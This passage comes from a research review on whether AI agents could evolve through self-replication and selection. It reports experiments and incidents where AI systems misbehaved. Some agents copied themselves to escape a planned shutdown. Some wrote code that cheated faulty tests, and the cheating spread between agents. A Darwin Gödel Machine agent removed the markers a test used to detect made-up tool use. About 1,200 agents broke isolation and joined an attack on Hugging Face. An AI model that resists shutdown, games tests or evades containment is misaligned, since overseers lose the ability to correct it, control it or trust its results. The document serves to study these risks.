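The success rates above are for agents that people told to copy a model or built to spread. There is less evidence on how often agents copy themselves unprompted. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent with an unrelated task came across signs that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself to another machine. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although the success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

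Conflict between agents can also lead them to release self-replicating malware. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three copies of the same Claude model were each told to move shared software to a different programming language. The agents ended up using self-replicating programs against each other. The malware copied itself but the agents did not copy themselves, so their role resembled that of people who release worms.

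In most of these experiments, the agents had to plan each copy. Pan and colleagues recorded plans that averaged about 30 steps and changed as the agents ran into problems. Tumours and older worms lack this foresight. The argument from precedent allows for it, since an agent could plan each copy without planning for its descendants to dominate anything. But evidence that agents can plan a copy doesn't show that selection, acting without foresight, would make them spread.

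### Changes that pass to later copies

Agents that copy a model's weights exactly can still pass on notes. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, according to 华尔街见闻, each generation left notes on the problems it had met while setting up the model. The notes raised the share of successful installations from 45% to as much as 84%. If each copy makes the same number of attempts, that raises R by nearly 90%. Later copies used what earlier ones had learned, so the gain did not require competition between variants.

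Hintze showed that much smaller models can inherit random errors. Each model generates the text of a program, which works as its genome. Running the program trains a new model to generate the same text. Because a model chooses each character partly at random, it sometimes makes a mistake, and the next model learns the text with the mistake in it.

In the first version, about 14 of every 20 copies were exact, and the errors in the others all broke the program, as almost any change to the code did. Hintze then added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer ignores. In one copy, "ever" became "evs." in a comment. All 20 of that copy's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

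These models had about a million weights and had learned little besides their own genome. Hintze also had a real language model with 600 million weights train a successor on text it produced. After training on two billion tokens, the successor copied the genome well, but on standard tests its margin over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Hintze estimates that making 100 better copies, each trained on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics chip.

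### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can also spread without any agent copying itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

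Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and compared three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence without seeing any cheating, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was absent and the record was empty.

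Models also differ in how readily they copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may change with the task.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A rejected entry still showed them code that passed the faulty test. Warnings worked better if they came early. With one cheater in an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

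Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid assigned only the planted cheating neighbour at random. Agents tend to have more cheating neighbours on problems and in rounds where cheating is common anyway. On one of the two problems, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. On the other, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The 11% is about 21 agents per network, but only about six agents could have seen the planted cheat, so most of the early cheaters must have started without copying it. Some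 may have reacted to seeing honest code fail, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in another experiment.

Cheating spread through Vaid's networks by horizontal transfer, passing between existing agents as drug-resistance genes pass between bacteria and macros pass between Word viruses. The number of agents stayed the same, and cheaters left no more successors than honest agents did. A behaviour can therefore become common in a population of agents even when none of them reproduces, and removing the agents that first showed it may not stop it once others have acquired it.

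The cheating passed only weakly to successors, so selection could have little effect on it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Ideas can spread in a similar way if they include instructions to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared programming project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected if it ended up promoting the belief in its own memory file. Harmless beliefs spread in most of the models tested. The belief in AI supremacy spread in three models but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.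 Adding a short warning to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune.

The researchers bred these messages by having a language model rewrite a pool of prompts over successive generations. They scored each prompt by how well its belief spread and used the scores to guide the next round. Prompts bred in teams where the first agent could message everyone did poorly when the first agent could message only one other, because selection had fitted them to the original arrangement. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk limited, but expect larger systems of agents to give contagious variants more chances to evolve.

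### Selection by tests that people set

The best-known experiment in selection among agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with testing. The system begins with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses one or more parents from an archive of earlier agents.
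2. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. It adds working agents to the archive and discards the rest.

The archive keeps agents that aren't the best, since a mediocre agent may have better descendants. Over the main run, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents changed the code around the model, such as its editing tools, but not the model's weights.

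People control selection in this experiment. The agents write the variants, but people chose the problems, and the agents cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. An agent that solves more problems has more descendants only because of those rules. The experiment shows that language models can make large changes to a program without breaking it, which overcomes the obstacle that kept ordinary worms from evolving. It doesn't show which traits would spread if no one were scoring the agents.

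*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to decide which lines to pursue. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. People still decide what counts as an improvement in these systems. In the simulated market with 20 arithmetic agents, the researchers' payment rule and software also determined which agents the system copied.

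### Reproduction without a performance score

A few experiments leave reproduction to the agents or to the rules of their environment. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents on a grid with sources of energy. Staying still used one unit of energy per step, moving used two and reproducing used 150, and an agent died when its energy ran out. The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but the agents reproduced when energy was plentiful, and agents running on several models attacked others when it was scarce. Births and deaths don't amount to selection without heritable variation, however, and the experiment mainly studied how the agents behaved.

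Hintze comes closest to combining copying, heritable variation and selection. In the main experiment, 100 tiny models, each with about 27,000 weights, could each use up to 40 trillion calculations per generation. Training a model used some of these, and making each offspring used another trillion. The environment then drew 100 of all the offspring at random to form the next generation, without using a test to rank the models. A lineage grew if its members needed few calculations to train and made copies that worked.

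Hintze deliberately started with a poor copier. The ancestor left 24 offspring on average, of which one or two were exact copies. For three generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models worked. Then two mutations that each disabled two lines of the genome improved the training and spread through the population. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, and all 88 working models descended from the same two mutations.

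An earlier version of the experiment ended differently because Hintze chose parents by how few resources their training took. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation. As in the Avida test, selection favoured a high score on the researcher's measure at the expense of what the researcher wanted.

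Hintze also found that selection can stop evolution. In another set of 400 populations, models copied their weights directly, with small random changes, and competed at a simple task, catching falling blocks. Their average accuracy rose from 50% to no more than 60%. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out as damage built up. In 12 surviving populations with the same rate, a mutation disabled the line of code that made the changes. Models with this mutation copied themselves exactly, and they took over because none of their offspring had fatal errors.

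A model that mainly varied the part of its genome that controlled catching did much better. Its lineage reached a perfect score after 107 generations, although in this experiment Hintze scored the task and chose which offspring to continue with. The result supports the earlier suggestion that agents could copy most of their files exactly and edit only a few.

Of these experiments, only Hintze's population of 100 combined all three ingredients without a score for performance. Its members could do little except reproduce their own code, and a closed environment ran them and kept them off the network. Capable agents have copied themselves, and their copies have made further copies and used inherited notes. But none of these studies reports that one variant of a self-copying agent displaced others because of changes it passed on to its copies. When variants of capable agents did compete, the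 researchers' software selected which ones to copy.

To test the whole process, researchers would have to let capable agents copy themselves with edited instructions in a contained network, and compare the variants that spread with those in a control where copies survive at random. The experiment would also have to run for many generations. A variant that starts as 1% of the population and grows 10% faster per generation than the rest would take about 48 generations to reach half the population, and Guan and colleagues' worm averaged about five generations in a week.

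## Observations of AI agents in public use

Outside the laboratory, people copy and change AI systems on a far larger scale than in any experiment. They share prompts, retrain published models and set up agents from shared files. They rarely record what they copied or from whom, so the evidence is more like field observations of an invasive species than a controlled trial.

| Case | What spreads | What varies | Who decides which variants spread |
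|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot personas, 2025 | Prompts and notes that define a persona | Wording, name, professed beliefs | Users, often passing on text a chatbot wrote |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | One model's style, through later models | Warmth and tone | OpenAI, under pressure from users |
| Open-weight models | Weights | Further training, file format, licence | Developers choosing a model to build on |
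| Moltbook agents, 2026 | Configuration files and stock messages | Persona, beliefs, posting rules | Mostly the agents' owners |

### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a blog post by Adele Lopez (2025), describes ChatGPT users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in the chatbot and began posting on its behalf. The personas' writings dwell on spirals, recursion and consciousness. Users share two kinds of text. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A *spore* is a longer set of notes that defines a particular persona, so that its user can restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

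A seed is a replicator if the persona it produces leads the next user to post seeds too. Lopez found users who posted seeds in this way, and some who designed and tested seeds for the purpose. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona later directed a project, such as spreading seeds or spores, in about 30% of cases. But nobody has counted how many new users a typical seed reaches, so R is unknown.

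These are case reports. Lopez searched by hand for the pattern in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This method finds people who post in public and misses those who keep their persona private or who see a seed and ignore it. The post puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. Two thousand cases would be about one in 95,000 daily users, but the true number of cases could be much higher or lower.

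Personas can also be similar without one descending from another. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, based partly on the fact that users were upset to find other people with the same "insights". Millions of people were talking to the same model, GPT-4o, which could produce much the same text in separate conversations.

The timing suggests that most of the cases came from GPT-4o. They surged at the start of April 2025, days after an update to the model, and fell off in August, when OpenAI withdrew it. A population with an R below 1 that depends on new arrivals would behave this way. Some new cases appeared after the withdrawal, but OpenAI restored the model within days, so these cases don't show that seeds could keep the personas going without it.

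Lopez reports outcomes ranging from preventing a suicide to causing one, and judges most cases harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforced its user's false beliefs. Psychosis was uncommon. Heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to best predict who was affected, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the persona rather than from problems the person already had.

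Readers disagreed about whether comparing personas to parasites explains anything. One commenter objected that people spread the texts because they believe them and want to help what they take to be a conscious being in trouble. Another replied that texts claiming consciousness and rights will spread whether or not the claims are true. These views are compatible, since people's belief in a text can make it spread more than others. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison predicts, which is a fair challenge when the evidence consists of cases that someone chose because they fitted a pattern.

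### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage to decide how long to keep it, and by 12 August all paying users had it again (Willison 2025). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after the protest brought it back.

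Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify eight months of posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two reasons.

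Both studies searched for the hashtag, so they missed people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care. A small group also wrote much of the material. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's 61,846 posts from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) stated in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Only paying users were offered the model, so the share among them was higher if that figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT.

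Keeping a model in service for longer counts as selection only if its traits also pass to later models. There is some evidence that GPT-4o's traits did, as OpenAI wrote that feedback from its users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and controls for warmth. This fits Hendrycks's loose idea of retention better than it fits copying, because developers built the traits into new models.

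OpenAI also overrode some user preferences. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and in September it began switching some emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The campaign shows that users' attachment to a model can influence a developer's decision, but OpenAI still made the decision.

Attachment could have this effect even if the model doesn't plan it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that companies may keep such systems running longer than is technically best. One campaign can't show how common this is. A better test would compare many retired models to see whether the ones people were attached to lasted longer or had more influence on their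 successors.

### Families of open-weight models

The best records of which AI models descend from which come from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, where developers can state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. A developer can make a new model by training an existing one further (*fine-tuning*), compressing its weights (*quantization*), adding a small trained component or merging several models.

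AI models vary widely in how many other models are derived from them. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Other lines run to nearly 40 generations, and the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves. But people seldom use the distant descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models two or more steps from their original account for 7% of downloads.

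Laufer and colleagues also measured how traits change from parent to offspring. The licence changed in 15% of cases and the listed task in 23%. Two offspring of the same model tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what random changes would produce. This suggests that developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping support for languages other than English. In the Price equation, such shared changes belong in the term for change during transmission, not the term for selection.

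The comparison used the models' public descriptions, not their weights or behaviour. Publishing tools generate parts of these descriptions automatically, which could make sibling models look more alike than they are.

Alibaba's Qwen family has also come close to taking over as the base for new derivative models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. A variant with a constant growth advantage of about 24% a month would have risen as fast as Qwen.

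Qwen's rise was not runaway spread, however, because Alibaba kept releasing new Qwen models in many sizes and developers chose to build on them. In biological terms, humans controlled the selection and kept introducing new founders. The download figures are also a poor measure of how many copies are running. Lambert and Brand point out that automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download it once and use it on a large scale.

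People can also lose control of a model once others have copied it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 models whose makers had removed the safety training. It found that these models had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, and that copies remain available after the original is gone.

Even these family trees have large gaps. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their parentage. Researchers can try to infer parentage from the models' weights, but a recent method, in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), assumes that no intermediate model is missing. This assumption is unlikely to hold where developers can delete models or never publish them.

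### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People connected agents running on OpenClaw, which read and answered each other's posts. Within days the agents seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language.

People were heavily involved in the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that a person could post as any agent. The paper estimates how much the agents did on their own from the timing of their posts. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more, and its posts become less regular when a person tells it to post.

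Li divided the standard deviation of the time gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six themes that drew wide attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

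Irregular timing does not prove human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet their median gaps between posts or comments were under four minutes, and the busiest agent's was 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Because the study counted comments as well as posts, its results are not directly comparable with Li's, but they suggest that Li's figure of 54.8% could be too high.

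An agent that posts every four hours without help may still be following rules its owner wrote, so a regular schedule doesn't prove independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some give their agents more freedom than others.

Li cites a study in which about a third of messages on Moltbook duplicated a few viral templates. But four accounts, posting within a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. A count of copies on such a site may therefore mostly measure the activity of a few owners.

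Li estimates that the distinctive features of a thread started by an autonomous agent lost half their strength every 0.72 replies, so about 38% remained after one reply, compared with about 30% in threads started by people. Selection has little to act on when features fade this quickly. Almost 94% of comments also replied directly to a post, so there were few long chains in which anything could accumulate.

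People caused the clearest harm. *When Agents Talk* describes how they got around the site's check that users were agents, then ran spam campaigns and planted hidden instructions for other agents to follow. None of these studies traced which earlier configuration files people had adapted to make new ones, so they can't show whether some kinds of agent spread because of what they inherited.

### The Hugging Face break-in and self-sustaining populations

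METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on a message board during a security test in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had started the agents, and more joined as they found the board, so the incident is evidence of goal-directed coordination, not selection.

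As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a self-sustaining population of AI agents outside human control. METR (2026) reported in June that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. That statement predates the break-in. It also concerns what agents try to do, and a population could sustain itself without trying to gain power.

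To document a self-sustaining population of agents, observers would have to show that copies kept producing copies after people stopped adding new ones and maintaining old ones. The closest thing to such a test happened by accident on Moltbook, when a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours. Afterwards, owners had to set up new login details for every agent. About three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous never reappeared in Li's data.

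A small population of agents on rented or stolen machines might leave no public trace. The personas became known because their users posted about them, and the Moltbook agents because they were on a public site. Companies that host models could look for agents that keep running without a paying customer or a human owner, but outside researchers do not have those companies' records.

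## Arguments over whether the comparison holds for AI agents

No self-sustaining population of AI agents is publicly known, so the case for expecting one depends partly on how closely agents resemble replicators that have already spread out of control. The main writers on the subject agree that unsupervised evolution of AI agents would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether the people who build, buy and modify AI systems control selection well enough to prevent it.

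### Competition and selfish traits

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies.

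Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them. Similarly, an agent that a business can easily switch off is less likely to survive than one that has become part of its daily operations, and both results can happen without anyone wanting them.

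In both examples people do the copying, which looks like artificial selection. Hendrycks replies that competition constrains people's choices so tightly that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful. A company that rejects a profitable but risky agent may lose business to one that adopts it. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

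However, whether competition favours selfishness depends on what the competition rewards. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) found that self-replicating programs settled on non-destructive strategies, even when they had to earn their energy by solving tasks together. Hendrycks also accepts that a selfish agent may do best by cooperating or giving up some power, and that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would fare badly among competitors. Knowing that a population meets Lewontin's conditions is therefore not enough to predict which traits will spread.

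### Breeding for ability

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that people still control much of the selection among AI systems, but doubt that this control will last. Farmers bred plants and animals for traits that didn't help them escape, such as the taste of milk or the size of corn stalks, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect this to make AI systems harder to control, whereas thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control.

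In open environments, selection could proceed without human direction, and imperfect containment would then favour AI systems that evade it. AI systems also share resources with people, and an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that people need. The researchers therefore say that humans must have absolute, central control over AI reproduction.

The earlier calculation of partial control suggests that a control could miss some copies and still work, as long as it keeps R below 1 for every variant, including the most evasive. But defenders don't know in advance how evasive that variant will be.

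Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. People have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without having become harder to control. But a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, while some skills developers want in a general agent, such as writing code and setting up software, are also ones it needs to copy itself. Success rates in copying experiments have risen quickly. Boudry may be right that ability doesn't create a wish to escape, but a more capable agent is harder to stop if a person or a faulty instruction gives it one.

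### The case from domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. People killed dogs that attacked them, or stopped those dogs from breeding, so selection favoured meekness and obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that it matters who controls reproduction. OpenAI decided what to build and release, rather than GPT-4 producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

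Boudry and Friederich also place AI development well below the top of Godfrey-Smith's scale of Darwinian populations, because developers often make large, deliberate changes instead of small random ones and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. They rate most computer viruses low on the scale because the viruses have no source of variation.

An AI system that is "domesticated" in their sense can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for lethality, as some people have bred dogs to fight. By Hendrycks's argument, competition could also push companies to breed systems that nobody would choose freely.

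Boudry and Friederich respond that two competitive industries, aviation and nuclear power, became safer. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and face lawsuits. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety.

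They acknowledge that AI differs from both. Regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for them to do the same, and its designers don't fully understand how it works. Plant breeders once worked with as little understanding, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. AI's ability to copy itself matters more for runaway spread. Regulators can ground a fleet after a crash because unsafe aircraft can't build more aircraft, but they may be unable to recall a program that copies itself.

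Boudry and Friederich don't claim that their argument covers such a program. They expect that AI systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off if they reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It regards current language models as essentially helpful, but warns that selection could favour "virality" if agents could replicate and their copies varied.

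*Getting Back to Nature* points out that domestication is also not always a one-way process. A commenter on Boudry's essay says that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so escaped AI systems might keep much of their trained docility. That would depend on which systems escaped. People have already removed the safety training from thousands of open-weight models, and a feral population could start with one of those.

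### Many selectors or one

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. When anyone can download and change a model or an agent template, many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants spread. The three researchers think this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan. Because they wanted different things, they produced many different breeds, and Boudry argues that diverse human preferences likewise make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

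The records of open-weight models only partly support this. Developers were free to choose different models, yet most came to build on the Qwen family, and those who started from the same model tended to change it in similar ways. These findings show that having many selectors doesn't guarantee diversity, though neither shows selfishness spreading.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that selection continues after a model's release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour whatever holds people's attention, and attackers may favour offensive skill. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but attributes the harm to human aims rather than blind evolution, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could for profit.

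Darwin, though, described a middle case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich also discuss. In *unconscious selection*, people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. This describes the spread of chatbot personas in 2025 fairly well, since most users who passed on seeds don't seem to have been trying to breed a more contagious prompt. Human choices can therefore spread a harmful trait that nobody meant to select.

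Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that people could lose control to AI through a process that depends even less on evolution. Estep finds that several usual ingredients of natural selection, such as large populations of variants and regular generations, are absent or limited in AI. But the companies that run AI systems already protect them from interference, obtain money, chips and energy for them, and let them make a growing share of decisions. If this continues, AI could become dominant without having any drive of its own or copying itself.

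### Deception and outward tests

In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argued that AI models are already skilled at deception, making it hard for people to tell which systems are safe to copy. Boudry attributes the deception mostly to training on human writing. If researchers put a model in a story about a rogue AI, it continues the story. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations while developers keep retraining models to remove it.

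*PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a reply from Müller and colleagues, who argued that the origin of the deception doesn't matter. They said that deception learned in training also gives a system leverage over people, which it might use to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry answered in a later essay that a deployed model has nothing at stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

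Developers and users decide which models to keep and imitate partly based on their impressions, so a model that seems better than it is may have more influence on its successors. Harris's model of self-designing programs shows how this could favour deception. Boudry asks for evidence that deceptiveness has increased over several generations of real models because it helped them get copied, but nobody has shown this.

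Boudry and Friederich also suspect that the argument is circular, because an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders. This objection is fair for scenarios in which the AI plans the deception, but it doesn't apply to the Avida organisms that slipped past Ofria's test, because they had no aims.

The two sides also disagree about what testing can achieve. Müller and colleagues write that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years. But unlike a breeder who misjudges one puppy, a developer who misjudges a model may release millions of copies with the same fault. A system that passes 1,000 independent tests could still fail about three times in 1,000 uses, or 3,000 times in a million.

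An agent can also do well on an outward test without fixing the problem the test is meant to detect. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* cites an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect it.

### How near the danger is

In a *PNAS* commentary, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but called the three researchers' estimate of how close it is "overstated". The researchers had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards autonomous selection. Boudry objected that people chose its tests and that none of its agents reproduced on their own in the wild.

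In their reply, Müller and colleagues cited two experiments with self-copying agents. They said that the agents in one copied themselves without explicit prompting, and that those in the other exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. The second description is misleading, because Air and colleagues prepared the target machines and told their agents to break into them. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that this copying did not result from evolution. The experiments are good evidence that agents are acquiring the means to spread, but not that autonomous selection has begun.

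In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry found the comparison misleading, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled the evolution of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited the risk. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route in advance.

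Computer worms weaken Boudry's point about the virus's history. Slammer did not evolve in the wild, and it infected almost every vulnerable machine within minutes because a person had designed it to spread efficiently. A replicator can get dangerous abilities from natural selection, from its designers or, in an AI agent's case, from its training.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue for planning around the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several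 countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused.

The declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, which partly answers this objection because the costs Boudry lists would be taken into account. Boudry is also open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The dispute over timing therefore makes little difference to the case for such a ban, though it matters more for costly restrictions on AI research.

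### The arms race with malware

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and would be very hard to eliminate completely. But Boudry expects an arms race like the one between malware and security companies, in which neither side wins for good. New malware gains an advantage for a while, then defenders catch up long before it has infected every computer. Boudry adds that predators and parasites rarely wipe out the species they feed on.

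The worm records support only part of this argument. Most computers escaped Slammer because they didn't run the software it attacked, not because defenders stopped it.

The rule about parasites and predators suits species that have lived together for a long time. Introduced species, such as the brown tree snake on Guam, are a major exception. The rule also has a survivorship problem, because a parasite that wiped out its only host would have died out too, and biologists would be less likely to know about it. Boudry names one exception, the people who hunted several large Ice Age animals to extinction. This is a problem for the argument because those hunters could plan. Boudry responds that feral AI systems, unlike the hunters, would face domesticated AI as a capable opponent.

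The history of malware may also offer little evidence about evolution. In a comment on the essay, Boudry describes worms and viruses as "constantly mutating", whereas Boudry and Friederich write in their paper that most computer viruses have no source of variation. The evidence from worm outbreaks better supports the paper. If the paper is right, defenders have spent decades fighting programs that people revised by hand and have had little practice against programs that evolve.

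### Measurable thresholds

The distinction between human-controlled and autonomous selection is hard to use in regulation unless someone can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI agent and the software around it:

1. Whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own.
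2. Whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later versions.
3. Whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models.
4. Whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement, profit or success at evading controls.
5. Whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world.

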